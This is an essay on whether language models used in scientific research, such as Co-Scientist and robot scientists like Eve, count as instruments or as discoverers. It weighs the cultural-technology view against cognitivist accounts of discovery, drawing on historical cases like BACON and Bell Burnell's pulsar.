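# Whether language models in research are tools or agents of discovery

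## What the dispute is about

Scientists now use language models to propose hypotheses, design experiments and prove theorems. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that produces new text, code or proofs in answer to a prompt. People disagree over whether such a program is an instrument, like a microscope, or a contributor that can make discoveries itself. In one recent case, Filippo Menolascina, a bioengineer at the University of Edinburgh, used Co-Scientist, a system built on Google's Gemini model, to ask why the liver drug resmetirom helps only a narrow group of eligible patients. The output named the NLRP3 inflammasome, a protein complex that sets off inflammation, as the link between inflammation and metabolism in liver disease, and experiments later confirmed the hypothesis, according to Google DeepMind's *Accelerating discovery of liver disease mechanisms*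 (2026).

### Three questions behind the word "tool"

Someone who replies that Co-Scientist is just a tool may be making any of three claims. The first is about whether the system is an instrument, which people use for their own ends and which has no ends of its own, or an agent in the philosophical sense, which acts for its own goals or reasons. The second is about whether it discovered the NLRP3 link or helped Menolascina discover it. The third is about who gets the credit, and who must answer for the finding if it turns out to be wrong.

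Being an agent is not enough to make someone a discoverer. A field assistant who collects water samples has goals, but nobody calls the assistant the discoverer of a bacterium that a microbiologist later finds in the samples. Philosophers dispute whether agency is even necessary. Duede and Friedman argue in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery* that discovery depends on dealing successfully with gaps in knowledge, not on mental abilities such as competence or awareness of one's own limits. If they are right, something with no aims might still make discoveries.

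Credit and responsibility do not follow automatically from the discovery either, and they may fall to different people. A scientist who dies before publication keeps the credit for a result but cannot correct it. The head of a laboratory may have to answer for a junior colleague's faulty measurement. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) calls the system a "partner" in research but, in the same sentence, explicitly makes users responsible for any decisions based on its output, an arrangement that is unusual between human partners.

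Researchers also give different labels to systems that work in similar ways. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a system that generates hypotheses about how AI models work, runs experiments on those models and revises the hypotheses based on the results. It calls the system a scientific instrument. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) calls a system with a broadly similar cycle a scientific discovery agent. Engineers use "agent" for any language model that runs in a loop with tools such as search, code and laboratory software. A "research agent" in this sense may or may not be an agent in the philosophical sense.

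A dispute in September 2026 shows how the questions get confused. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that its new molecular biology laboratory had made its first discovery. In 21 hours, 950 Claude agents had flagged a repeating pattern around a known enzyme. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports one biologist's reply that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the cluster does. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, reported that Anthropic's own experts did not know what this one does. The biologist's objection is about what the agents did and would apply equally to a graduate student who had found the same pattern, so it leaves open whether Claude is an instrument.

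### How a language model comes to propose a hypothesis

Engineers begin by training the model on text. Stephen Wolfram, in *Can AI Solve Science?*, takes training from examples, often including a large body of human scientific writing, as the mark of what people now call AI. At each position in a text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that really came next more probable. In symbols, it lowers the sum

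−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t. The formula contains no term for truth or novelty. But a model cannot predict the wording of thousands of papers on liver inflammation without capturing a good deal of what those papers report, such as which proteins belong to which pathways. It can then produce likely continuations of sentences that nobody has yet written. Some of those are hypotheses.

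Further training uses scores in place of examples. The model produces many answers to a problem; human raters, another model or an automatic check scores them; and the procedure makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. David Silver, who led Google DeepMind's work on game-playing systems, expects learning by trial and error to carry machines beyond what people know. Mihai, in *Is AI Becoming a Scientific Collaborator, More Than a Tool?*, gives AlphaZero as the classic example: the program reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. Chess, though, supplies an indisputable score at the end of every game. A mathematical proof in a language that a computer can check comes close to that. A claim about liver disease does not, until someone does the experiment. (Whether training by reward gives a model aims of its own depends on one's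 theory of agency.)

Next a scientist writes the prompt, which sets the problem and often the constraints on an answer. In Co-Scientist, a supervising agent breaks the problem into steps and passes them to specialised agents, all based on Gemini. The model draws each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed, rather than looking up a stored answer, so the same prompt can yield many different hypotheses. Some will be trivial, some wrong, and some already published.

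The rest of the process sorts and improves them. Google DeepMind describes the loop roughly as follows:

1. A generation agent writes hypotheses, drawing on papers and data, and a proximity agent groups similar ones so that the search does not crowd into one corner.
2. A reflection agent writes a criticism of each hypothesis, covering correctness, quality and novelty.
3. A ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs, sometimes through a simulated debate, and updates a rating for each.
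4. An evolution agent rewrites and combines the leaders, and the new versions go back into the tournament.
5. A meta-review agent draws on the debates to improve later rounds and writes the final proposal for the scientist.

The ratings follow the Elo system from chess. If hypotheses A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the standard formula gives A an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)). A hypothesis rated 200 points above another should therefore win about three comparisons in four. The winner gains points, and gains more if it had the lower rating.

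A high rating shows that a language model preferred a hypothesis, which is weaker than evidence that the hypothesis is true. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) notes that the tournament does not calculate a likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data if a given hypothesis were true. Google DeepMind responds to such worries by saying that Co-Scientist uses most of its computation to check hypotheses against the literature and against databases of chemicals and proteins. These checks should catch many errors about what people already know, but they are less useful for the new part of a hypothesis, because nobody has tested it.

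People help to assess and test what these systems propose. When the Co-Scientist team looked for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a panel of 30 experts assessed the system's hypotheses and its list of drugs, according to AACR's *Agentic AI Brings Bots to the Bench* (2026). Google Research says all three of its laboratory evaluations, on drug repurposing, new treatment targets and antimicrobial resistance, had "expert-in-the-loop guidance". Robin, a similar system from FutureHouse, also ranks its candidates in a tournament judged by a language model. A person then runs the laboratory experiment, and the system analyses the raw data eight separate times and takes the consensus.

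People choose the problem, write the prompt, pick from the ranked list, do the bench work and decide what to claim. The dispute is about how much this contributes to the discovery. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, argues that the scientist's part can shrink to setting the objective, prompting the system and supervising it, and that people no longer necessarily supply the main knowledge and creative contributions. *DiscoveryAgent* has an "autonomous" mode in which the system pursues its own hypotheses without a scientist's input. Yet its developers suppose that human direction helps a lot in choosing which hypotheses to pursue, and in the steered mode they have the scientist question the whole research record before making that choice. The two positions are compatible, because a choice that takes a scientist ten minutes can decide whether a month of computation produces anything useful. We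 therefore can't tell who made the discovery by counting the steps a machine performs.

### Discovery and justification

For most of the twentieth century, the majority of philosophers of science set aside, on principle, the question of who or what counts as having an idea. Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher, distinguished the *context of discovery*, the way an idea arises, from the *context of justification*, the way scientists test and defend it. Karl Popper drew a very similar line in the 1930s. For example, the chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake. Chemists accept the ring because of how benzene behaves, and the daydream is not evidence for or against it.

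Popper concluded that how a new idea occurs to someone may interest psychologists but is irrelevant to the logic of science. Reichenbach went further, writing that logic offers no rules from which anyone could build a "discovery machine" (quoted in Arabatzis, 2006, *On the inextricability of the context of discovery*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* describes two arguments that kept philosophers from studying discovery. The first is that a new idea is an intuitive leap, so there is no reasoning in it to analyse. The second is that, even if there is plenty of reasoning, describing how people actually think is a job for psychology or sociology, while philosophy deals with norms.

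Experiments test the NLRP3 hypothesis in the same way whether it came from Menolascina, a dream or a program, so its origin does not matter to anyone who only wants to know if it is true. Whether what Co-Scientist did counts as discovery depends on how much of the process the word covers. In 1840 William Whewell counted three elements: a "happy thought", the work of binding the known facts together under it, and verification. Most later philosophers used the word for the happy thought alone, or for that and its elaboration. Co-Scientist has a fair claim to the NLRP3 discovery in this narrower sense, but at most a share of it in Whewell's, since verification took laboratory experiments. The biologist who dismissed the enzyme pattern was also using the word broadly.

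Part of the disagreement is verbal, but it affects who gets credit and what can be claimed. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, warn that machine learning can now generate hypotheses on a scale that threatens to hinder science unless verification keeps up. When hypotheses are plentiful and tests are scarce, there is more reason to credit the tester and to be careful about what a test supports. Co-Scientist's leukaemia candidates showed promise in cell lines, and Nature Asia's *AI research assistants that may accelerate scientific discovery* (2026) adds that any use as therapy would need rigorous preclinical and clinical work. For results like these, *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) allows only the claim that the system generated candidates that received laboratory support "in expert-guided settings", a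 much weaker claim than the discovery of a treatment.

### Machine discovery before language models

Computer scientists were trying to program discovery while philosophers were leaving it to psychology. DENDRAL, which Edward Feigenbaum, Joshua Lederberg and Bruce Buchanan started in 1965, worked out the structure of molecules from mass spectrometry, a technique that breaks molecules into fragments and weighs them. It relied on rules of thumb from chemists. Its successor, Meta-DENDRAL, inferred new rules from data about where molecules break, and Manyika (2026), in *Introductory Notes*, calls it the first program to automate discovery. By the late 1980s such systems had run into trouble because extracting rules from experts was slow and expensive, and the rules failed on unusual cases.

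Herbert Simon, Pat Langley and their colleagues took on the philosophical problem directly. They treated discovery as a search through possible solutions, with rules of thumb to steer it. Their program BACON looked for regularities in tables of numbers. If two quantities rose together, it tried their ratio; if one rose as the other fell, it tried their product; if a quantity stayed constant, it recorded a law. Applied to the planets, with distance from the sun D (Earth = 1) and orbital period P in years, rules of this kind lead to Kepler's third law:

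| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.52 | 1.88 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
| Saturn | 9.54 | 29.46 | 0.32 | 3.09 | 1.00 |

A planet's distance from the sun (D) and its orbital period (P) rise together, so the program divides D by P. The ratio D/P falls as D rises, so the program multiplies the two and gets D²/P. This product rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies D²/P by D/P and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet.

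BACON's result is impressive for such simple rules, and it counts against the idea that only an unanalysable leap could lead to Kepler's law. It is less clear that BACON discovered anything, because Kepler had published the law in 1619 and people had already picked out distance and period as the two columns to compare. The newer version of *Scientific Discovery* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the criticism that such a program cannot determine by itself which data are relevant or what form of law to look for. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected in 1985 that a computer could not devise new concepts, because it had only those in the language its programmers gave it.

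Ross King and colleagues described the robot scientist Adam in 2009. Adam combined a logical model of yeast metabolism with laboratory robotics. It generated hypotheses about which yeast genes code for particular enzymes, chose and ran experiments, and interpreted the results. The researchers then confirmed its conclusions by hand. The findings were modest but new. However, people had built the model of yeast metabolism, and it limited what Adam could propose. Another line of work, which *EvoSci* (2026) traces to the literature mining of Neil Smalheiser and Don Swanson in the 1990s, searched published papers for connections that their authors had missed. Co-Scientist's NLRP3 hypothesis descends from that idea.

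Specialised machine learning followed, including AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and then came language models. Jedlička regards the early symbolic programs as auxiliary because human scientists had explicitly formulated all of their logic and rules. Nobody wrote down the rules by which Gemini arrived at NLRP3. Language models also weaken Hempel's objection, because they have most of the vocabulary of science at their disposal and can coin new terms. They raise a different doubt, about how much of any proposal was already in their training text. Reichenbach's sentence may still be true on a strict reading, because engineers trained these systems on data and never found logical rules for having ideas. His expectation that no machine would take over "the creative function of the genius" looks much less secure.

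The two lines of work have since joined. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden have added language models and automated reasoning to Eve, a robot scientist designed for drug discovery, and used it to study yeast. In *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, Wik (2026) describes a closed loop in which the system identifies biological questions, recommends experiments and evaluates their outcomes with minimal human intervention.

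## The case that a language model is an instrument

A language model lets its user draw on what many other people have written, and defenders of the instrument view consider this the main fact about it. The best-known statement of the view is *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science* by Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025). They call the debate about large models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived" and class these models with writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracies.

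### The argument from culture

Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. People depend on technologies for using what other people know. Cultural technologies, such as writing, print, libraries and internet search, pass information on. Social technologies, such as markets, bureaucracies and elections, condense the knowledge and preferences of many people into something that others can act on, such as a price.
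2. These technologies work only because people have abilities that the technologies lack. People perceive and act on a changing world, build models of it, revise the models as evidence comes in, and set themselves new goals.
3. A large model is a statistical summary of text and images that people produced, and it generates more by sampling from that summary. It also relies on thousands of people who rate its answers, and on users who know how to ask.
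4. A summary of this kind does not perceive the world or set goals, and more data and computing power will not change that.
5. It does, however, give people access to information that others have accumulated, and it reorganises that information on a large scale.

Farrell and colleagues conclude that large models are a new kind of cultural and social technology, like print and markets. They aren't playing the models down, since they think those earlier technologies helped to transform whole societies. They also explain why so many people see an agent in a chatbot. Storytellers have always passed on information through invented characters, and Farrell and colleagues see the chatbot as the successor to Hercules and Peter Rabbit. People also talk about markets and states as if they had minds.

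Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, fills in the statistics. Training on text fits the model's probability distribution, p, to the distribution of the text, q. The average penalty that training tries to reduce splits into two parts:

E_q[−log p] = H(q) + D(q‖p).

The training penalty is the sum of H(q) and D(q‖p). H(q) is the unpredictability of the text itself, which training cannot change. D(q‖p) measures how far the model's distribution is from the text's, and it is zero only when the two match. Training can therefore lower the penalty only by making the model imitate the text more closely. A prompt selects part of the distribution, and the answer is a sample of what tends to follow such words. The model can respond sensibly to a prompt that was not in its training text because the fitting treats similar contexts alike, which statisticians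 call smoothing.

Shalizi concludes that models are "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval" and lack even the sort of goal that a thermostat has. Telling a model to be an agent, Shalizi argues, only makes it produce the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent. Shalizi says models offer "stored and accumulated intellect", using a distinction from the historian Jacques Barzun. For Barzun, intelligence belongs to a living individual and dies with that person, while intellect is intelligence that a community has stored in forms such as the alphabet.

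One of the two weakest parts of this case is the equation, which describes training on text, whereas engineers now go on to train models with rewards. Shalizi grants in a footnote that one can deliberately fit a model to a distribution other than that of its training text, that training on human ratings partly aims to do this, and that the possibilities are huge. When a proof-checking program gives the reward, training moves the model towards proofs that pass, whether or not anyone has written anything like them.

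The other weak part is the claim that models have no contact with the world. Farrell, in a post excerpted in *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025), traces it to work by Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik, who expected models to face sharp limits in useful innovation because they deal with text about the world and never with the world. (Not everyone who calls models cultural technologies agrees. Leif Weatherby, author of *Language Machines*, denies that the value of culture comes from its connection to the material world. That is easier to believe of poetry than of a hypothesis about liver disease, which is true or false of livers.)

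Farrell and Shalizi restated the worry in 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*. They argue that training a model to perform well on average makes it more accurate in common situations but less accurate in rare ones, so it is likely to handle anything "genuinely novel" badly. But they say they are setting aside uses such as protein folding to concentrate on society, so this most recent version of the view is not aimed at the scientific cases. Farrell and colleagues had already allowed in 2025 that an artificial system could in principle acquire the human abilities, though they judged that all such systems were still very far off. In the robot scientist Eve, the language model is still a summary of text, but the system as a whole interacts with yeast.

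### Technologies for knowing

Farrell and colleagues classify models by their place in society, whereas Alvarado (2023), in *AI as an Epistemic Technology*, classifies them by their place in inquiry. Alvarado defines an epistemic technology, meaning one to do with knowledge, by the setting people design it for, the material it works on and the operations it performs. A looser definition, covering anything that enables researchers to go on acquiring knowledge, would include the laboratory's coffee maker, Alvarado observes. AI meets all three of Alvarado's criteria because people build it for use in inquiry, and it manipulates data by predicting and analysing.

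A language model differs from most laboratory equipment because it can perform steps, such as prediction and analysis, that would otherwise be part of a scientist's own reasoning. *What kind of trust does AI deserve, if any?* (Alvarado, 2022), following the philosopher Paul Humphreys, notes that a bulldozer adds to people's physical abilities and a microscope adds to their perception.

Alvarado's account describes what kind of tool a model would be, but it doesn't establish that a model is only a tool. In a note, Alvarado leaves open that such artefacts may themselves be epistemic agents, because they carry out "unequivocally epistemic tasks for us". The classification gives this possibility some support. A device counts more clearly as an epistemic technology when it performs more of an inquiry, but that also makes it odder to insist that only the user is inquiring.

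Buccella (2026), in *Should We Expect AI to 'Do' Science?*, argues that AI may never be able to automate science, partly because models learn about the world only through data that people prepare. AlphaFold, whose developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, needed a large body of known protein structures to learn from. Buccella infers that it provides no new knowledge on its own and only makes existing information easier to analyse. This inference is doubtful, because one could say the same of Kepler, who depended on Tycho Brahe's tables of planetary positions, and his third law was still new knowledge. A correct prediction of a protein structure that nobody has measured is new knowledge too.

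Buccella's other argument, which does not depend on where the data come from, is that science gets its authority from human abilities, values and ways of living. Generations of researchers with different interests argue, interpret and agree on standards, and a theory with evidence behind it becomes a discovery only within that shared practice. In Buccella's example, it took nearly a century of work to get from early speculation about DNA to an accepted structure. Buccella thinks that handing the whole enterprise to machines would produce a caricature of science.

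This is a good reason to think that people must decide what science is for and what it accepts, but a weaker reason to think that only people can make discoveries within it. Chess, too, exists only because people care about it, made its rules and hold its tournaments, yet a program can find a move that no player had seen.

### What three instruments add to their input

The simplest way to test the instrument view is to compare what goes into a familiar device with what comes out. Menolascina asked Co-Scientist a question about a liver drug, and it returned the NLRP3 hypothesis, which was not in the question.

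A printing press reproduces the type a printer has set, so it affects how widely a text spreads but not its content. Comparing Co-Scientist to a press, or to Shalizi's library card catalogue, which directs a reader to a book somebody else wrote, would be fair if Co-Scientist had returned a paragraph from an existing paper.

A microscope reveals detail in a specimen that is too small to see with the naked eye. The image changes with the specimen, but it would stay the same if every textbook on the liver were rewritten. When a language model has only its training text, its hypothesis depends on what people have written about livers and not on any particular liver. An image can therefore serve as evidence straight away, while the NLRP3 hypothesis had to be tested in experiments first.

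The contrast is less sharp for systems that learn to read raw data. Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, points out that traditional instruments apply a fixed rule, grounded in physics, which scientists calibrate against known standards. In what Žliobaitė calls learned measurement instruments, training sets the rule. A system that estimates a physical property from an image may use features that no one defined, and it takes over judgements from scientists, such as which patterns matter and which are noise. Žliobaitė concludes that this makes the distinction between instrument and agent less clear, but denies that it gives the system intentions or understanding.

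When a calculator multiplies two ten-digit numbers, the result is probably a number that nobody has ever written down. Yet nobody credits the calculator with a discovery, because the rule for multiplication already fixes the answer and anyone who follows the rule will get the same one. Returning something that no one put in is therefore not enough to count as a discovery.

Shalizi illustrates the point with a story from Herbert Simon's memoirs in which people did a computer's work. In January 1956, Simon and Allen Newell had written Logic Theorist, a program for proving theorems, but their computer had not arrived. They wrote each part of the program on an index card and gave the cards to Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students, who proved the theorems by following them. Simon thought the participants, the youngest of whom was nine, were no more responsible for what they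 were doing than the slave boy whom Socrates leads through a geometry problem in Plato's *Meno*. If the theorems had been new, most people would have credited Newell and Simon, who wrote the cards.

Running a trained language model is fixed arithmetic followed by a random draw, and in that respect the model resembles a calculator. But while the rule for multiplication makes a product right, whether NLRP3 is the right answer to a question about liver disease depends on the liver, not on the model's arithmetic.

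The market, which Farrell and colleagues also use, is a better comparison than any of these three. The price of wheat comes out of thousands of trades, and a baker can learn from it that wheat is scarce without hearing about any failed harvest. Farrell and colleagues write that prices and election results both depend on and go beyond what individual people know. So a social technology can produce something that nobody put into it without having goals of its own. Friedrich Hayek, whose account of prices they rely on, later described competition as a "discovery procedure". Accepting that phrase means separating discovery from agency, as Duede and Friedman do for AI.

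### Harari's objection

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari rejects the comparison with earlier technologies. In *Artificial Intelligence*, he writes that Gutenberg's press could copy the Bible but could not write new commentaries on it or compose a new holy book, and that AI can do both. In an interview, *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, he says, "You invent a printing press, you decide what to print." With AI, he says, the system starts to decide which books to print and eventually which new AIs to develop. Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* reports that at Davos in January 2026 he compared AI to a knife that can decide for itself whether to cut salad or commit murder.

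Harari conflates two abilities, writing and deciding. He is right that a language model can write, and that is enough to make the printing press a poor description of what it does. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) describes the difference more precisely. Culture evolves through the creation, transmission and selection of ideas, and AI may increasingly mediate all three as people come to depend on it, whereas a press only transmits ideas. The same work starts from much the same premise as Farrell and colleagues, that language models are products of accumulated culture, yet it also calls them "new agents". That premise does not by itself settle the matter in favour of the instrument view.

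Harari's point about deciding is less secure. His examples include AIs in banks that decide whether to give someone a loan and AIs in universities that decide whom to accept. In the bank's case, a program computes a result and the bank has arranged to act on it. A thermostat decides when the heating comes on in the same limited sense. The examples don't show a system choosing for goals or reasons of its own, which Harari needs in order to conclude that AI is an agent in the philosophical sense. Margaryan (2025) responds directly to Harari in *AI is not an agent*, calling his picture "erroneous but increasingly dominant".

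### Three replies

Defenders of the instrument view can answer that a new commentary on the Bible, if it recombines thousands of old ones, still passes on what their writers knew. Farrell and colleagues say something like this about a person who asks a chatbot for help with a job application: the person is really dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants. The idea is partly testable. Shalizi mentions influence functions, which estimate how much the probability of an output would change if one training document had counted for slightly more. If a few documents account for most of a hypothesis, the model has mainly passed on their content. If the influence spreads thinly over a hundred thousand documents, it is hard to name anyone whose idea it was. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) raises that difficulty about philosophical conversations with language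 models: if the words are not the model's own, it is unclear whose they are, since a Google search could not find many of the more striking phrases. (Such a search can rule out only copying of the exact words from pages that Google covers.)

The reply would also rule out some human discoveries. In 1986 Don Swanson noticed that some papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while others reported unusually viscous blood in patients with Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of the circulation. He proposed fish oil as a treatment. Both findings were already in print, but nobody who wrote the earlier papers had thought of the proposal, so they had not transmitted it to anyone. A defender may answer that Swanson, unlike a model, understood what he was proposing, but that objection is about competence, not recombination. Farrell and colleagues themselves expect large models to help people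 find "patterns invisible to any particular human", and a pattern that no person has seen is not a message from one person to another.

Another reply is that people choose the question and pick the output. Patent offices reason similarly when they treat AI as an inventor's tool. The strength of this argument depends on how much of the narrowing the person does. If a scientist asks which of about 20,000 human protein-coding genes matters in a disease, and picks the right one from the model's shortlist of eight, the model has narrowed the field by a factor of 2,500, or log₂ 2,500 ≈ 11.3 bits, and the scientist by a factor of eight, or 3 bits. If the model returns 5,000 genes, it has contributed 2 bits and the scientist 12.3. This calculation leaves out the value of asking a good question, which may be greater than either contribution. But the person's share of the narrowing can vary widely,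 so the fact that a person picked the output cannot settle every case in the same way, and the records of particular discoveries matter.

The fact that nobody, including its makers, can predict what a language model will propose doesn't make it an agent, because dice are unpredictable too and they are not agents. Shalizi suggests that people may miss this because few of them have experience with devices that sample from complicated distributions, since games of chance use simple, uniform ones. But the argument doesn't show that a model is like dice in other ways. A fair draw from 20,000 genes would pick a given gene once in 20,000 tries on average, so if a model does much better than that, randomness doesn't explain its success.

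### When the model also selects and checks

All three replies are easiest to accept when a model only writes suggestions and a person does the rest of the research, but research agents now do much of that work too. Co-Scientist ranks its own hypotheses in a tournament, *DiscoveryAgent* can pursue its hypotheses without a scientist's input, and the results of Eve's experiments inform its next proposals.

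Selection can turn even poor guesses into good results. If one proposal in a thousand is correct and the check is perfect, 3,000 independent proposals will yield at least one success with probability 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. The quality of the check then matters more than the quality of the guesses. If the check passes every correct proposal but also one wrong proposal in a hundred, only about 9 per cent of the proposals that pass are correct, because wrong proposals are far more common.

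The strength of the argument about recombination therefore depends heavily on how a hypothesis is checked. When one language model criticises another's hypothesis, both draw on much the same human writing, so a defender of the argument can still say that the system is sifting what people already knew. An experiment on yeast adds something that nobody had written down. A computer that verifies each step of a new proof also adds something, in the sense that it establishes a result nobody had established. Once a system proposes a claim that passes a test of that kind, "it only transmits" no longer describes well what the system did, although it may still describe where its vocabulary and methods came from.

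The reply that people choose the problem and pick among the candidates also weakens. If the system ranks the candidates, the scientist does little or none of the picking, but still chooses the problem and the standard that a result must meet. Those are large contributions, though in the autonomous mode of a system like *DiscoveryAgent* a person may make them only once, in general terms, before the work begins. Žliobaitė would add that a scientist still has to judge whether a result deserves belief and answer for that judgement, but this happens after the system has produced the finding.

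The point about dice still holds, because unpredictability is not a sign of agency even in a system that selects and checks. Selecting does not make a system an agent either. Žliobaitė's learned instruments select when they rank some variables above others, as does a market when it drives out products that nobody buys. Farrell and colleagues suggested building societies of models that debate one another and look for gaps in human expertise, and they saw even these as new ways to use a cultural technology.

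Their classification can therefore treat a system that proposes, selects and tests as an instrument, but only if models have no goals. In that case, the system remains an instrument even when it finds something no person had thought of. A system with goals would be more than an instrument, however much it draws on human writing.

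## Whether a discoverer must understand what it finds

In 1974, farmers digging a well near Xi'an, China, struck pieces of clay figures. Archaeologists identified them as part of the Terracotta Army, buried near the tomb of China's first emperor. Few people would say that the farmers made a scientific discovery, although nobody had known the figures were there. Many philosophers think the farmers lacked the understanding that discovery requires. If discovery does require understanding, a language model that proposed, selected and tested a correct hypothesis about liver disease without understanding it would not be its discoverer, whether or not the model had goals.

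### What the cognitivists require

Duede and Friedman use "cognitivist" for the view that a discoverer must have certain mental abilities. Bergamaschi Ganapini (2025), in *Can AI Make Scientific Discoveries?*, applies a version of this view to AI. She holds that a discovery is an epistemic achievement, a success in coming to know something, and that current AI lacks the competence and the capacity for self-reflection that such an achievement requires. One of her examples is a Roman child who found the Domus Aurea, Nero's buried palace, by falling through a hole, and whose knowledge played no part in the find.

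She states two conditions for discovery, which Duede and Friedman quote. Under the *competence principle*, a finding counts as someone's discovery only if it is linked to, or expresses, that person's competence in the relevant field. The finder can show this competence by reasoning towards the result in a way that specialists recognise, or by explaining afterwards why the result matters. Under the *meta-reflection principle*, the finder must also have some insight into that competence, including its limits.

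The palaeontologists Neil Shubin, Edward Daeschler and Farish Jenkins meet both conditions. In 2004, after years of searching on Ellesmere Island in the Canadian Arctic, they and their teams found *Tiktaalik*, a fossil fish with a mobile neck and strong ribs that belongs to the transition from water to land. They knew what kind of animal was missing from the fossil record, where it was likely to be, and what they could and could not learn from their methods.

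It is hard to show that an AI system satisfies the competence principle because its workings are opaque. If nobody can tell which features of the data led to an answer, nobody can rule out that those features were accidental. A language model will give reasons when asked, but they may not be the reasons that produced the answer. As Duede and Friedman point out, this justifies suspending judgement about whether the system is competent, but not concluding that it isn't.

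They add a third condition, the *domain knowledge principle*, which requires a discovery to come at least partly from applying a general understanding of the field. They draw it in part from Halina's *Insightful artificial intelligence* (2021), which compares AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, with clever animals. Some ravens can raise food hanging on a long string on their first attempt by pulling up a length, standing on it and pulling again. Psychologists who credit the birds with insight look for the ability to try out actions in the mind before performing them and a general knowledge of how things such as string behave.

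AlphaGo has something like the first ability, because it plays out many simulated games before it makes a move, but it lacks the second. Engineers trained it on a 19 × 19 board under one set of rules, and it cannot cope with variants that a human player would pick up in minutes, such as Tibetan Go, which gives extra points for holding all four corners. Halina still credits AlphaGo with changing how people think about Go, which is an unusually demanding kind of creativity. But Halina explicitly leaves open how creative problem solving relates to scientific discovery, so the principle is more Duede and Friedman's construction than Halina's.

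Discovery may also require imagination. Stuart, in *The Role of Imagination in Social Scientific Discovery*, treats a discovery as an agent's act of interpreting an object in a new way that solves a significant theoretical problem. On this view, the mould in Alexander Fleming's dish only triggered the discovery of penicillin, and the discovery itself was Fleming's interpretation of the mould. Stuart argues that some interpretations need imagination. If a person in a field study says "I'm fine", the researcher has to consider that this may be untrue, why the person said it, and whether the researcher's own outlook is affecting the interpretation. All of this requires researchers to think about situations that are not in front of them.

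This argument covers only social science that interprets what people mean. Stuart assumes that machines can already make quantitative discoveries, so the argument gives no reason to deny that a program could discover a protein's role in liver disease.

### Did Bell Burnell know what she was looking at?

Duede and Friedman's reply depends heavily on one historical case. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell Burnell, a doctoral student at Cambridge, was reading paper charts from a new radio telescope when she noticed a mark she called "scruff". The signal came from the first known pulsar, a spinning star whose radio signal reaches Earth in regular pulses. Duede and Friedman say she could not explain the mark or tell whether it fitted astrophysical theory, and learned its significance only afterwards. They think it would be absurd to deny that she discovered the pulsar, so competence cannot be essential. They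 use the same case to reject the other two principles. She compared the scruff with the rest of her charts, which took no general knowledge of astrophysics, and her only relevant insight into her own abilities was that she did not know what to think.

Her own accounts make her sound much more competent. In *Little Green Men, White Dwarfs or Pulsars?* (1979) she describes helping to build the telescope for two years, then being solely responsible for operating it and analysing the data. It produced 96 feet of chart a day, which she read by eye. After the first few hundred feet she could recognise interference and the flickering radio sources the telescope was designed to find. The scruff did not look exactly like either, and she remembered seeing it before in the same patch of sky.

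The University of Cambridge dates the first recording of the radio source to 6 August 1967 and the first recording of its pulses to 28 November. For several weeks before the pulses appeared, Bell Burnell went to the observatory each day to make faster recordings and got only receiver noise. When she finally recorded the pulses, 1⅓ seconds apart, her supervisor, Antony Hewish, thought they must be man-made. Bell Burnell did not see why they could not come from a star, which she put down to "a truly remarkable depth of ignorance".

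In *Reflections on the Discovery of Pulsars* (2009), Jocelyn Bell Burnell attributes the discovery partly to understanding how her own telescope and receivers behaved, and partly to knowing too little theory to dismiss the signal. A cognitivist can accept this, because her skill in reading charts was competence in radio astronomy. Her case does refute the stricter principle that the finder must be able to say at the time what the finding means.

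Bell Burnell's discovery is also a poor counterexample to the requirement of meta-reflection. She recognised that the mark was neither of the things she had learned to identify, and that she did not know what it was. This is a good example of insight into the limits of one's competence. Duede and Friedman suggest that a suitably programmed AI without such insight might also have gone on collecting data. That may be true, but nobody had built such a machine. Bell Burnell herself wonders whether a computerised search would have been open enough to pick up such an unexpected signal.

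Bell Burnell recounts a near miss by another astronomer. He was surveying the northern sky in the mid-1960s when, early one morning, the recorder's pen began to sweep rhythmically across the chart. He thumped the recorder, the pen went back to normal, and he went home. He had made the first observation of a pulsar other than hers, and it happened to leave the telescope's view as he hit the machine. He could presumably read a chart as well as Bell Burnell could, but nobody calls him a discoverer, because he took the signal for a fault instead of investigating it, as she did with hers.

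### Revealing a gap and closing one

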